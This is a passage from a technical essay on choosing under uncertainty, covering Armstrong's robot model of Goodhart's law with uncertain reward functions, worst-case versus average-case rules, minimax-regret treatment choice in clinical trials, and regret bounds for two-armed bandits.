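At beliefs of 50.1% and 49.9%, as in Armstrong's original case, the coin's average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.501, so the guarantee lowers the average reward by 0.001 per turn. At 90% and 10%, it lowers it by 0.4. In general, the loss is the probability of the more likely reward function minus one half. A designer who has little confidence in the robot's beliefs could therefore get the guarantee for a very small loss in the first case, but would need a much better reason to choose it in the second.

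This guarantee holds only in expectation, because the coin has a one-half chance of putting the robot on the wrong side permanently. If the robot knows the number of turns in advance, it can spend half of them on each side and be certain of earning almost 0.5 per turn, losing only a turn or so to crossing.

### Compromise and conflict

Armstrong then adds squares to the track. In one version, one new square gives a reward of 0.7 per turn under the left function and 0.5 under the right, and another gives 0.5 under the left and 0.7 under the right. If $p$ is the probability of the left function, the first new square averages $0.7p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.2p$, while the left square averages $p$. The left square is better only when $p > 0.5 + 0.2p$, which means $p > 0.625$. By symmetry, the right square is best only when $p$ is below 0.375. Between those values, the average-case rule chooses one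 of the new squares, so a robot can choose a compromise without using a worst-case rule.

In this version, averaging also gives a different result from the cruder method of maximising only the most likely reward function. On the original track, the two methods choose the same square because no square gives reward under both functions and both functions are equally easy to satisfy. With the compromise squares available, the cruder method still goes to the left square and averages 0.501, although a compromise square would average 0.6.

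The gap can be larger with more functions. Suppose a robot assigns 40% probability to a function that gives a reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and 30% to each of two functions that do the reverse. If it acts on the most likely function, it goes left for an average reward of 0.4, although going right would average 0.6. If the two functions that favor the right were merged into one with 60% probability, the robot would go right under this method. A robot that averages over the functions goes right whether or not they are merged.

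In Armstrong's other version, one new square pays 1.5 under the left function and −0.1 under the right, and the other does the reverse. If the left function has a 50.1% probability, the first new square averages about 0.70, well above the plain left square's 0.501, so the robot chooses it. If the right function is true, the payoff is −0.1, which is worse than if nobody had switched the robot on. The two people from earlier would still have agreed to this beforehand, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7.

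| Squares available | Average reward at 50.1% | Reward if left function is true | Reward if right function is true | Best guarantee with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right only | 0.501 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| With compromise squares | 0.600 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| With conflict squares | 0.702 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

If the robot's belief in the left function falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the two middle reward columns swap. If the left function is the true one, this small error reduces the robot's reward per turn by 0.2 with the compromise squares, by 1 on the original track and by 1.6 with the conflict squares.

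Armstrong first described the conflict case as "negative-sum", meaning that one function's gain was smaller than the other's loss. A commenter objected that the conflict squares give more total reward than the compromise squares, 1.4 compared with 1.2. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the discussion moved to the shape of the trade-off between the functions.

We can plot each square as a point, with its reward under the left function on the horizontal axis and its reward under the right function on the vertical axis. The outer edge of these points is the *Pareto boundary*, where no plan can do better under one function without doing worse under the other. On the original track, the boundary is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The compromise squares make it bulge outwards, so a robot with an intermediate belief chooses an intermediate square. The conflict squares move the ends further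 apart but leave the line between them straight, and the robot's choice jumps from one end to the other when its belief crosses 50%.

Armstrong expects flat boundaries more often when the functions are directly opposed, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. Two functions that only compete for the same resources are less worrying, because one plan may serve both. He thinks the flat case matters most if some candidate functions rate certain futures as worse than extinction.

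### Returns that fall with time

People usually gain less from more of a good thing when they already have a lot of it, and Armstrong adds this effect to the original track. If the robot has already spent $n$ turns on the square that a function rewards, the reward for the next turn there is $1/(\log n + 1)$ instead of 1. He also discounts later turns slightly. Without a discount no plan is best, because the ideal would be to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right. He concludes that for any discount and any beliefs, as long as neither belief is zero, the best plan returns to both squares infinitely often.

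This is a striking result for such a mild change, but "infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. Armstrong does not say when the robot switches. Ignoring travel and using natural logarithms, it first leaves the left square when another turn there is worth less on average than a first turn on the right. At beliefs of 90% and 10%, that happens when

$$\frac{0.9}{\log n + 1} < 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > e^8 \approx 2{,}981.$$

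After about 3,000 turns on the left, the robot spends two turns on the right and goes back. It doesn't return to the right until it has spent about 1.5 million turns on the left. By its tenth turn on the right, it has spent about 1.2 trillion on the left.

The discount makes this worse. Armstrong says it can also represent a chance that the experiment ends on each turn. If that chance is 1%, the robot has about a one in ten trillion chance of lasting until its first visit to the right. In practice, it stays left for ever, as it did with constant returns.

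At 50.1% and 49.9%, however, the mild decline is enough to make the robot divide its time almost evenly, with about 1.06 million turns on the left for the first million on the right. Steeper declines have a large effect even at 90% and 10%. If returns fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the robot would spend 81 turns on the left for each turn on the right. If they fell as $1/n$, it would spend nine. Falling returns can produce the sharing that people want, but how much they produce depends heavily on how fast they fall.

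A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the exact rate may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate causes a milder version of the original problem. Averaging over several possible rates doesn't obviously help, because the functions whose returns fall slowest reach the largest totals and may dominate the average. In reply, Armstrong proposed rescaling the functions to prevent this, which makes the choice of scale more important.

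### When the average can be trusted

Armstrong ends with four conditions under which he thinks people should not unduly fear Goodhart's law. First, the robot should average over the reward functions instead of maximising the most likely one. Second, it should include the true function among those it considers, without penalising that function's probability. Third, the functions should be on a common scale. Fourth, they should reflect any diminishing returns. He considers the second condition the hardest to meet.

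Suppose the true function gives a reward only on the middle square. A robot that considers only the left and right functions goes left and earns nothing. Tossing a coin between left and right also earns nothing. The worst-case rules give no protection here because they guard only against the functions in the uncertainty set.

In an example from the discussion of *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), another of Armstrong's posts, someone's true reward is $x + 2y$, but $y$ has always been 10, so they have never noticed that it matters and decide to maximise $x$. They start with $x = 2$, for a true reward of 22. Raising $x$ to 10 brings the reward to 30. But $x$ and $y$ draw on a shared pool and can't total more than 20, so raising $x$ further reduces $y$. At $x = 20$ and $y = 0$, the true reward is 20, less than at the start.

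Neth explains when this happens in general, starting from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: if resources are limited and the measure always rises with the features it includes, maximising it eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. This need not do harm. The person above would have reached the best possible reward, 40, by maximising $y$ and ignoring $x$. Neth calls his condition for harm Actual Balance: some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The example meets this condition, because no state with $y = 0$ is worth more than 20 and the person began with 22.

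Having several measures doesn't escape the argument if they all omit the same feature. Their average is another measure that omits it, and so is their minimum. Neth makes the same point about a method from machine learning that requires good performance on a whole set of measures. (The problem returns when several models learn a reward from the same human judgements and share the same errors.)

### Too little probability

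The true reward function can be in the set and still have too little weight. Armstrong worries about learning methods that favour simple hypotheses, because what people want is probably complicated. Suppose there are two candidate functions, and such a method halves the weight of the true one because it is more complicated. If the true function ends up with a probability of 49.9%, it would have had about 67% without the penalty, so the preference for simplicity has made the robot favour the wrong function.

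The ex ante agreement fails in this case too, because it assumed that each function was equally likely to end up with the higher probability. If the true function instead ends up with the lower probability four times in five, following the more likely function earns 0.2 per turn on average, while flipping a coin still earns 0.5. Armstrong would prefer to correct the probability, and treats forcing the robot to be "fair" between the functions as second best. But correcting the probability requires knowing how large the penalty was, which isn't needed to flip a coin.

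How much weight is enough? Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that a true function with a weight below one half has no guarantee of any consideration, because the best plan for all the others may be the worst plan for it. The reasoning is easy to make exact when every function runs from 0 to 1. Let the true function have weight $w$. The plan that is best for it has an average of at least $w$, even if every other function rates that plan at 0. The robot's chosen plan must do at least as well on average, and the other functions can contribute no more than $1 - w$. The true function's own reward $r$ therefore satisfies

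$$wr + (1-w) \ge w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \ge \frac{2w-1}{w}.$$

A weight of 0.9 on the right reward function guarantees about 0.89 of the maximum reward, a weight of 0.6 guarantees one third, and a weight of one half guarantees nothing. The original robot shows that a weight just under one half can yield nothing, since it gives the right function 49.9% and scores 0 on it.

In his reply to Demski, Armstrong said that the threshold applies only when the true function is roughly linear in resources. If reward drops steeply once some important quantity runs low, causing a shortage lowers the average a lot, and a robot that knows this will avoid doing so. Demski was more inclined to rely on similarities between the functions. Functions given weight because they fit the same evidence should rate many plans similarly, which makes it harder for a plan to score well on most of them and very badly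 on one. Both men said that neither suggestion gives a guarantee without further assumptions.

Demski also mentions combining the functions by multiplying their rewards together after raising each to the power of its function's probability. The product is zero if any function's reward is zero, so the robot would never abandon one entirely. With constant returns and beliefs of 90% and 10%, this rule divides the robot's time nine to one. Its average reward is then 0.82 per turn, 0.08 less than if it stayed left, but it is guaranteed 0.1 per turn under the right function. Multiplying one function by 10 leaves the best plan unchanged, so the rule doesn't need a common unit. However, it needs a meaningful zero and doesn't work with negative rewards like those on the conflict squares.

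### A common scale

Averaging gives more influence to reward functions that can reach large numbers. Suppose a robot assigns 70% probability to a function that is hard to satisfy, where the best plan earns 0.2 per turn, and 30% to an easy one, where the best plan earns 1. Weighted by probability, these rewards are 0.14 and 0.3, so the robot pursues the less likely function. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize's value. With enough candidate functions, the robot pursues a few that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable.

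Armstrong proposes rescaling the functions. If both run from 0 to 1, the averages become 0.7 and 0.3, and the robot pursues the more likely one. He says that every standard method of rescaling introduces some distortion, but that they all remove this problem. That seems too quick, because if both functions count lives saved, the smaller figure means there is less to gain, and rescaling discards that information. A commenter observed that stretching a function's scale affects the choice in the same way as raising its probability. So anyone who rescales is in effect choosing new probabilities, and has to justify them in the same way.

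### The minimum against the average

Armstrong had already defended averaging in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, provided the chooser properly accounts for everything known and unknown. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group working on when an agent should stop short of full maximisation, accepts the theory but doubts that this condition is met. If the agent's beliefs are correct, maximising the average does as well as anyone can with the available knowledge, but if they are mistaken, the average is itself an imperfect measure and Goodhart's law applies to it too. Adding beliefs about how wrong the first beliefs are doesn't solve the problem, because the added beliefs can also be mistaken.

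One response is to stop averaging and maximise the lowest reward over the set. Karwowski et al. (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a training method that does this when the true reward function is uncertain. Armstrong considered the idea in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) and preferred the average. His main objection is that maximising the minimum ignores trade-offs. If there were a trillion trillion quantities, only some of which mattered, and it were bad for any of those to fall below zero, an agent that maximised the minimum would have to protect every quantity, whatever it had to sacrifice. If one were already below zero, the agent would give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of raising it.

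Armstrong also argues that anyone with a good reason to expect the minimum to work better can use that reason to improve the average. If choosing by the average leads to a particular disaster, the chooser can estimate how bad it is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then include those estimates in the average. This argument is persuasive when someone can name the disaster, but less so for dangers nobody has thought of. Armstrong also concedes that people may be too poor at judging their own biases to build the better average in practice.

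A commenter on the same post described a case where planning for the worst case is right for a different reason. A vehicle has to cross ground where an enemy has laid landmines, and the driver can't predict where they are. The enemy will have chosen the positions that are worst for the driver, so the driver is right to expect the worst arrangement. The robot would be in a similar position if an opponent who knew it would stay left chose the true function. The robot would then earn nothing by staying left, but it would still earn 0.5 per turn by tossing a coin that the opponent couldn't foresee.

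### If the robot could find out

Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, objected that the model leaves out learning. He thinks a system that acts on uncertain human preferences needs to gather information about them. If it can, he thinks settling on maximising either the most likely reward function or the average one is almost always worse than gathering information. Armstrong agreed that a chooser goes wrong if it is in a learning process but acts as though it is not.

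The calculation supports Shah. At 50.1%, learning which function is true would raise the robot's average reward from 0.501 to 1 per turn. Over 1,000 turns that is a gain of 499, so the robot should be willing to spend nearly half its time finding out. Even at 90%, the gain is 100. At 50.1%, staying left instead of tossing a coin gains only 1 over the same 1,000 turns.

But an agent may stop learning before it has resolved its uncertainty. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski points out that an agent won't spend unlimited resources on investigating, and that at some point the evidence it can gather may no longer distinguish between the remaining reward functions. The agent is then in the same position as the robot. The doctor weighing blood pressure against tiredness could be in that position from the start.

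## A known arm, an unknown arm and one observation

Suppose a chooser, unlike Armstrong's robot, can learn a little about its reward. One arm succeeds with probability 0.4, which is known from long experience. The other succeeds with an unknown probability $\beta$, anywhere from 0 to 1. The chooser sees one trial of the unknown arm and then makes a single choice between the arms. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, so an arm's value is its probability of success.

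A doctor comparing an established treatment with a new one is in roughly this position, though usually with results from more than one earlier patient. Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, analyse this set-up for any number of trials.

The chooser needs a plan that covers both results. Let $z_0$ be the probability of taking the unknown arm after a failure and $z_1$ the probability of taking it after a success. The overall chance of taking the unknown arm is then $\pi(\beta) = (1-\beta)z_0 + \beta z_1$, and the expected reward is

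$$0.4 + (\beta - 0.4)\,\pi(\beta).$$

Each value of $\beta$ gives a different reward function, so the uncertainty set is the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Maximin and the trial

Always taking the known arm gives 0.4 whatever $\beta$ is. Any other plan has some chance of taking the unknown arm after a success or after a failure, so $\pi(\beta)$ is above zero for every $\beta$ between 0 and 0.4, and the expected reward for those $\beta$ is below 0.4. The maximin plan is therefore to take the known arm after either result.

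Unless the trial succeeds, the unknown arm might be worthless. A success rules that out, but the arm might still succeed only once in a million pulls.

Maximin adds very little protection here. The alternative is to follow the trial, taking the unknown arm after a success and the known arm after a failure. The expected reward of this plan is $0.4 + (\beta-0.4)\beta$, which has a minimum of 0.36 at $\beta = 0.2$. Maximin raises this guarantee by 0.04, but earns 0.6 less if the unknown arm always succeeds.

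As with Savage's ladder, more trials don't change a maximin chooser's decision. The chooser would take the known arm even if the unknown arm had succeeded in a million out of a million trials.

Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, proved a result of this kind for an innovation tested against a known status quo. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, extended it to problems where even unlimited data might not show which option is better. Their extension requires the status quo's lowest possible value to be the same in the cases where keeping it is right as it is overall. The known arm meets this condition because it is always worth 0.4.

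Maximin is no more useful if neither arm is known and both might be worthless. Every plan then has a worst-case reward of 0, so maximin ranks all plans equally, including the plan of choosing whichever arm looks worse after the trial.

### How far one trial lowers regret

Start without the trial. If the chooser takes the unknown arm with probability $\delta$, the largest regret on one side comes when $\beta = 0$, where it is $0.4\delta$. On the other side it comes when $\beta = 1$, where it is $0.6(1-\delta)$. As with the mix of A and B in the three-arm table, the best choice makes the two equal:

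$$0.4\delta = 0.6(1-\delta), \qquad \delta = 0.6, \qquad \text{worst-case regret} = 0.24.$$

The worst-case regret is 0.4 for always taking the unknown arm and 0.6 for always taking the known arm. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, derives the general formula and interprets $\delta$ as a share of a population. Under this reading, a health service would give the new treatment to 60% of its patients. Everyone's health would then not depend on one draw, but identical patients would get different treatments.

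Once there is a trial, ignoring its result and keeping the 60% rule is a mistake by any standard. An alternative is to take the unknown arm always after a success and with probability $\tfrac13$ after a failure. This plan chooses the unknown arm with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\beta$, which is above 0.6 when the unknown arm is better and below 0.6 when it is worse. It therefore beats the 60% rule at every $\beta$ except 0.4, where the arms are equally good.

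If the unknown arm is worse, a chooser who follows the trial takes it with probability $\beta$, so the regret is $(0.4-\beta)\beta$, which peaks at 0.04 when $\beta = 0.2$. If the unknown arm is better, the chooser misses it with probability $1-\beta$, so the regret is $(\beta-0.4)(1-\beta)$, which peaks at 0.09 when $\beta = 0.7$. One observation therefore cuts the worst-case regret from 0.24 to 0.09.

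The two sides are still unequal, 0.04 against 0.09, so the chooser can do better by leaning towards the unknown arm. Suppose they also take it with probability $\lambda$ after a failure. The chance of missing a better arm falls to $(1-\lambda)(1-\beta)$, so the largest regret on that side becomes $0.09(1-\lambda)$. On the other side the regret is

$$(0.4-\beta)\big[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\beta\big] = (1-\lambda)(0.4-\beta)(c+\beta), \qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

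The two factors containing $\beta$ add up to $0.4+c$, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives a maximum of $(1-\lambda)\left(\frac{0.4+c}{2}\right)^2$. Setting this equal to $0.09(1-\lambda)$ gives $\frac{0.4+c}{2} = 0.3$, so $c = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1/6$. The worst-case regret is $0.09 \times \tfrac56 = 0.075$, and it occurs at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.7$.

We can show that no plan does better by using a least favourable prior, which puts 75% on $\beta = 0.7$ and 25% on $\beta = 0.1$. After a success, the unknown arm averages about 0.67, so taking it is best. After a failure, the two values of $\beta$ are equally likely and the unknown arm averages 0.4, the same as the known arm. The best average-case plan under this prior has a Bayesian regret of 0.075, so no plan can have a worst-case regret below 0.075.

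It may seem odd to take an arm that has just failed its only test. The reason is that the known arm is rather poor. The unknown arm could be better by as much as 0.6 but worse by at most 0.4, so missing a good arm is the larger danger. If the known arm succeeded half the time, the two dangers would be equal, and simply following the trial would be optimal. (A chooser with more pulls to come might also try the failed arm in order to learn about it, but here there is nothing left to learn for.)

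| Plan | Lowest expected reward | Largest regret | Average reward under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the known arm | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Always the unknown arm | 0 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| Unknown arm 60% of the time | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.460 |
| Follow the trial | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.533 |
| Follow it, but take the unknown arm 1 time in 6 after a failure | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.528 |

### Two kinds of prior

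The last column of the table treats every value of $\beta$ as equally likely at the start. Before the trial the unknown arm then averages 0.5, so an expected-reward chooser would take it. Manski gives a formula for updating such beliefs. It uses *Beta priors*, a family of distributions with two settings, $c$ and $d$. After $n$ successes in $N$ trials, the average value of $\beta$ is

$$\frac{c+n}{c+d+N}.$$

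The uniform prior has $c = d = 1$, so the average is 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Since 2/3 is above 0.4 and 1/3 is below it, the expected-reward rule chooses the unknown arm after a success and the known arm after a failure.

With a more confident prior, the result may not change the choice made by the same rule. For a sceptic with $c = 2$ and $d = 8$, the unknown arm averages 0.2 before the trial and 3/11, about 0.27, after a success. Both are below 0.4, so the sceptic takes the known arm either way. For an enthusiast with $c = 8$ and $d = 2$, the unknown arm averages 0.8 before the trial and about 0.73 after a failure, so the enthusiast takes it either way.

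In a single trial the sceptic and the maximin chooser make the same choice for different reasons. Three successes in a row would raise the sceptic's average to 5/13, just short of 0.4, and a fourth would raise it to 3/7 and change the choice. No run of successes changes the maximin choice. Some priors also fix the choice whatever the data, such as one that gives no probability to any $\beta$ above 0.4, but they require a belief about $\beta$ that maximin does not.

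### From one trial to a clinical trial

Medical researchers use a different rule, the significance test. Under the usual 5% standard, the new treatment replaces the old one only if results this good would occur at most 5% of the time if it were no better. With a known success rate of 0.4, one success in one patient doesn't meet that standard because it would happen 40% of the time. Three successes in three patients would happen 6.4% of the time, which is still too often. The smallest trial that could change the decision has four patients, all of whom must recover.

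Manski and Tetenov compared this rule with the minimax-regret rule for known success rates of 0.25 and 0.75. In samples of more than ten, the test's worst-case regret was typically about five times as large. The test has smaller regret when the new treatment is worse, but this advantage is much smaller than its disadvantage when the new treatment is better. They also found that a much simpler rule, choosing whichever treatment has the higher success rate, came close to the minimax-regret rule. Manski calls this the *empirical success rule*.

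Manski had turned to minimax regret in 2004 for trials in which neither treatment's success rate is known. He did not find the optimal rule. Instead he put a ceiling on the regret of the empirical success rule, using an inequality that limits how often a sample average strays far from the true mean. With $N_a$ patients on one treatment and $N_b$ on the other, and outcomes between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret is at most

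$$\tfrac12 e^{-1/2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N_a}+\tfrac{1}{N_b}}.$$

With 100 patients on each treatment this is about 0.043.

The ceiling is very loose in small samples. *ELEVEN* (Schlag, 2006) gives an experimental design and a recommendation rule that together attain minimax regret exactly for two treatments, without a prior. The title is the number of tests needed to limit the error to 5%. Manski's formula would require 74 patients on each treatment for the same guarantee.

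Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, worked out exact rules for several trial designs. If both treatments have the same number of patients, the empirical success rule is optimal, with a coin toss to settle ties. When an innovation is compared with a known status quo, the rule is a good approximation to the optimal one, but Stoye warns that the approximation can be poor in small samples. In the one-trial example, the empirical success rule is to follow the trial, and its worst-case regret is 0.09, a fifth higher than the optimal 0.075.

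These results cover outcomes that are either a success or a failure. Schlag's method extends them to any outcome measured between 0 and 1 by randomly converting each outcome to a success or a failure. A patient's score of 0.7 becomes a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise. This discards information but keeps the worst-case guarantee, because the hardest cases for the chooser are those with only successes and failures.

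Exact analysis also shows that when both treatments are unknown, every second observation leaves the worst-case regret unchanged. In the hardest cases, each observation points to the better treatment with the same probability $a$. After two observations, the chooser picks the worse treatment if both point to it, and half the time if they conflict. The total probability of error is $(1-a)^2 + a(1-a) = 1-a$, the same as after one observation.

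### Minimax regret can ignore data too

Stoye's 2009 results also show a weakness of minimax regret. Trials usually record characteristics such as age or sex, and a planner can treat different groups differently. If nothing is known about how the groups' responses are related, the minimax-regret rule uses only the data from a patient's own group, so results from 60-year-olds don't affect the treatment of a 61-year-old. If the characteristic is continuous, so that nobody in the trial matches the next patient exactly, a rule that ignores all the trial data attains minimax regret.

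Manski had argued from his bounds that researchers pool different groups too readily. Stoye replied that this was a weak version of a pathological result, and so counted against the criterion more than against the researchers. As Manski recounts, Stoye later found a way to avoid that result, which is to limit how much success rates can differ between groups. Pooling everyone is then optimal when the limit is small, and separating the groups is optimal when it is large. But the planner has to choose the limit, and for many characteristics a particular number would be hard to defend.

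Data can also lose their value when some of the people to be treated could never have been in the trial. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, considers a study of volunteers, who may respond differently from everyone else. If volunteers are half the population, the worst-case regret is 0.25 however many take part. If they are a larger share but not everyone, enrolling more of them helps only up to some finite number.

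Montiel Olea and colleagues study a related case, in which a government considers a policy that other countries have tried. The effect at home may differ from the effect in the most similar country, but only up to a stated limit. If the limit is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, there is a single minimax-regret rule, which adopts the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. Above that, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and they can lead to different decisions on the same data. One of them always randomises, while another randomises only when the estimate is close to zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the second because governments dislike giving a policy to a random part of the population.

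The choice of rule also depends on what the chooser wants from the outcomes. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2026) replaces the average outcome with a quantile, such as the median. If the median outcome under the old treatment is known to be 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, then giving everyone the new treatment is a minimax-regret rule, whatever the trial results. If the known median is above one half, the only minimax-regret rule is never to use the new treatment.

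The data don't help here because a median can fall sharply when only a few people's outcomes change. Suppose 51% of patients on the old treatment score 0.4 and the rest score 0, so the median is 0.4. Moving 3% of patients to a useless treatment leaves fewer than half of all patients at 0.4, and the median drops to 0. Guggenberger and colleagues show that any rule with some chance of using the new treatment can therefore lead to a regret of 0.4. Never using it risks a regret of 0.6, if the new treatment would have given everyone a score of 1. Always using it risks a regret of 0.4, and no use of the data can improve on that.

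All of these results assume that the chooser knows how the data arise. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, also allows for error in that assumption. The paper still handles uncertainty about the prior by searching for the least favourable one, and it handles possible error in the data model by transforming the losses to give large ones more weight.

### The argument over priors

A Bayesian can object that minimax regret implies a prior that nobody believes. In the one-trial example, the implied prior is that $\beta$ is either 0.7 or 0.1, with odds of three to one. Worse, the implied prior depends on the experiment, and beliefs about a drug shouldn't depend on how many patients someone intends to test. With no trial, the least favourable prior puts 40% on $\beta = 1$ and 60% on $\beta = 0$.

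The 0.075 guarantee depends on the chooser following a plan made before the trial. Suppose the chooser instead waits for the result and then applies minimax regret afresh. A failure rules out only $\beta = 1$ and a success rules out only $\beta = 0$, so values arbitrarily close to these remain possible. The chooser therefore faces the no-data problem again, takes the unknown arm with probability 0.6 after either result, and has a worst-case regret of 0.24. Stoye notes in his 2007 paper that maximin and minimax regret both have this inconsistency when the chooser updates in the most natural way. The expected-reward rule doesn't, because the best plan made before seeing the data gives the same choice as maximizing expected reward under the posterior afterwards.

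The usual reply is that nobody has agreed on a prior. The sceptic and the enthusiast above would each ignore the trial and make opposite choices, and a regulator who has to answer to both can't just adopt one side's beliefs. Minimax regret doesn't require a prior, which is one reason Manski gives for using it. Stoye adds that it is preferable to maximin because it gives most weight to cases where the decision makes a large difference, while maximin gives most weight to cases where outcomes are bad, even if the decision hardly affects them.

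The reply is good here, partly because someone with a uniform prior would lose only about 0.006 in average reward by using the one-in-six plan to get the guarantee. The sceptic would lose more, about 0.055, but the sceptic's own choice has a worst-case regret of 0.6.

Minimax regret still requires an uncertainty set, and people can disagree about which set to use, but in this example that disagreement matters less than disagreement about priors. Restricting the set to $\beta \ge 0.2$ raises the chance of taking the unknown arm after a failure from one in six to one in five, and lowers the worst-case regret from 0.075 to 0.072.

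## Repeated pulls with observed rewards

A chooser who can pull many times and see every payout can learn which arm is better, but each pull spent on the worse arm costs reward. Suppose there are two arms and $n$ pulls, and each payout is the arm's mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the means differ by a gap $d$, total regret is $d$ times the number of pulls of the worse arm. The uncertainty set contains every pair of means with a gap of at most 1. (Without some limit, a single pull of a terrible arm could cost any amount.)

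### The hardest gap

When the gap $d$ between the arms' mean rewards is larger, each pull of the worse arm loses more reward, but the chooser needs fewer pulls to identify the better arm. After $m$ pulls of each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$, which shrinks to $d$ when $m = 2/d^2$. Telling the arms apart therefore takes about $1/d^2$ pulls, up to a constant. Each pull of the worse arm loses $d$ on average, so the total loss while learning is about $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$.

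If the gap is so small that $n$ pulls can't reveal it, the chooser makes mistakes throughout, at a cost of order $nd$. Regret is therefore of order

$$\min\left(nd,\ \frac{1}{d}\right).$$

The first term rises with $d$ and the second falls, and both equal $\sqrt n$ at $d = 1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 pulls, regret is largest at a gap of around 0.01, where it is of order 100.

This shows how a sensible method would perform, but a cleverer one might do better. To rule that out, suppose the chooser knows that one arm has mean $d/2$ and the other has mean $-d/2$, with either order equally likely. A payout of $x$ from the first arm is then exactly as much evidence for the first arm as a payout of $-x$ from the second. Both arms are equally informative, so exploring has no extra value, and the best plan is always to pull the arm that the evidence favours.

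After $t$ pulls, add up the payouts from the first arm and subtract those from the second. This total has a mean of $td/2$ or $-td/2$, depending on which arm is better, and a standard deviation of $\sqrt t$. The chance that it favours the wrong arm is $\Phi(-d\sqrt t/2)$, where $\Phi(-z)$ is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than $z$ standard deviations below its mean. The average regret of the best plan is

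$$d\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt t}{2}\right).$$

At $d = 1/\sqrt n$, the chance of error is still 31% at the end of the run, and the sum is about $0.37\sqrt n$. No method has a lower average over the two cases, so every method has at least this much regret in one of them. A chooser who doesn't know the size of the gap can't do better than one who does, so no method can guarantee regret of smaller order than $\sqrt n$.

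For 10,000 pulls, the figures are:

| Gap $d$ | $nd$ | $1/d$ | Smaller of the two | Best average regret if the chooser knows the gap's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| 0.025 | 250 | 40 | 40 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

The exact regret peaks at $0.53\sqrt n$, when the gap is about $2.5/\sqrt n$. The rough formula gives the right order, but its constants are unreliable.

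### Two arms, from three pulls to thousands

Much of the early work on this problem concerned arms that either succeed or fail. *Some Remarks on the Two-Armed Bandit* (Fabius and van Zwet, 1968) gives exact minimax-regret rules for very short runs. With three pulls, the rule starts with a random arm, repeats it after a success and switches after a failure. If the first arm succeeds and then fails, the rule stays with it for the last pull. If both arms have failed once, it picks at random. The expected regret is $1.5d - d^2$, where $d$ is the gap between the arms' success probabilities, and it reaches its maximum of 9/16 at $d = 0.75$.

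With four pulls, the rule is harder to guess. After a success and then a failure on the same arm, the chooser should pull that arm again with probability 4/5. The rule's largest regret is 0.617, which occurs at a gap of about 0.65. The journal version of the paper, Fabius and Van Zwet (1970), describes the algebra as apparently prohibitive for as few as five pulls.

In 1960, Walter Vogel had already found a simple rule with regret of order $\sqrt n$ over long runs of $n$ pulls. As Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan (2017) describe it in *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent*, the chooser alternates between the arms until one is far enough ahead in total successes, then pulls only that one. With 10,000 pulls, a required lead of about 29 successes minimizes the largest regret. That regret is about 38, and it occurs when both success rates are near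 one half and differ by about 0.019.

Other researchers gradually showed how close this is to optimal. Fabius and van Zwet raised Vogel's lower bound to $0.265\sqrt n$ by considering arms whose success rates add to one. This matches the $0.53\sqrt n$ above, because a success-or-failure payout has a standard deviation of at most one half. Bather raised the bound to $0.306\sqrt n$ in 1983.

Kolnogorov (2017), in *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit*, computed the minimax regret for normally distributed payouts by searching for the least favourable prior. When payouts have a standard deviation of 1, this prior makes the arms' common level almost completely unknown and gives each arm an equal chance of being better by $3.14/\sqrt n$. The minimax regret is then about $0.637\sqrt n$, or 64 for 10,000 pulls. Halving it for success-or-failure payouts gives 32, so Vogel's rule is within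 about a fifth of the optimum.

Kolnogorov assumed that the worst prior had only two possible gaps. He checked this by calculating the regret of the best plan for that prior at other gaps. The regret stayed below the same maximum except at very large gaps, where it came from having to try both arms at the start.

The same calculation shows that the chooser doesn't need to see each payout before the next pull. A trial that treats 1,000 patients one at a time and waits a week for each result lasts almost twenty years. Kolnogorov found that dividing a long run into 50 batches, with one arm per batch, raises the worst-case regret by only about 2%, but only if the arms have similar average payouts. If one arm is much worse, the first batch given to it adds a lot of regret, so he recommends starting with smaller batches.

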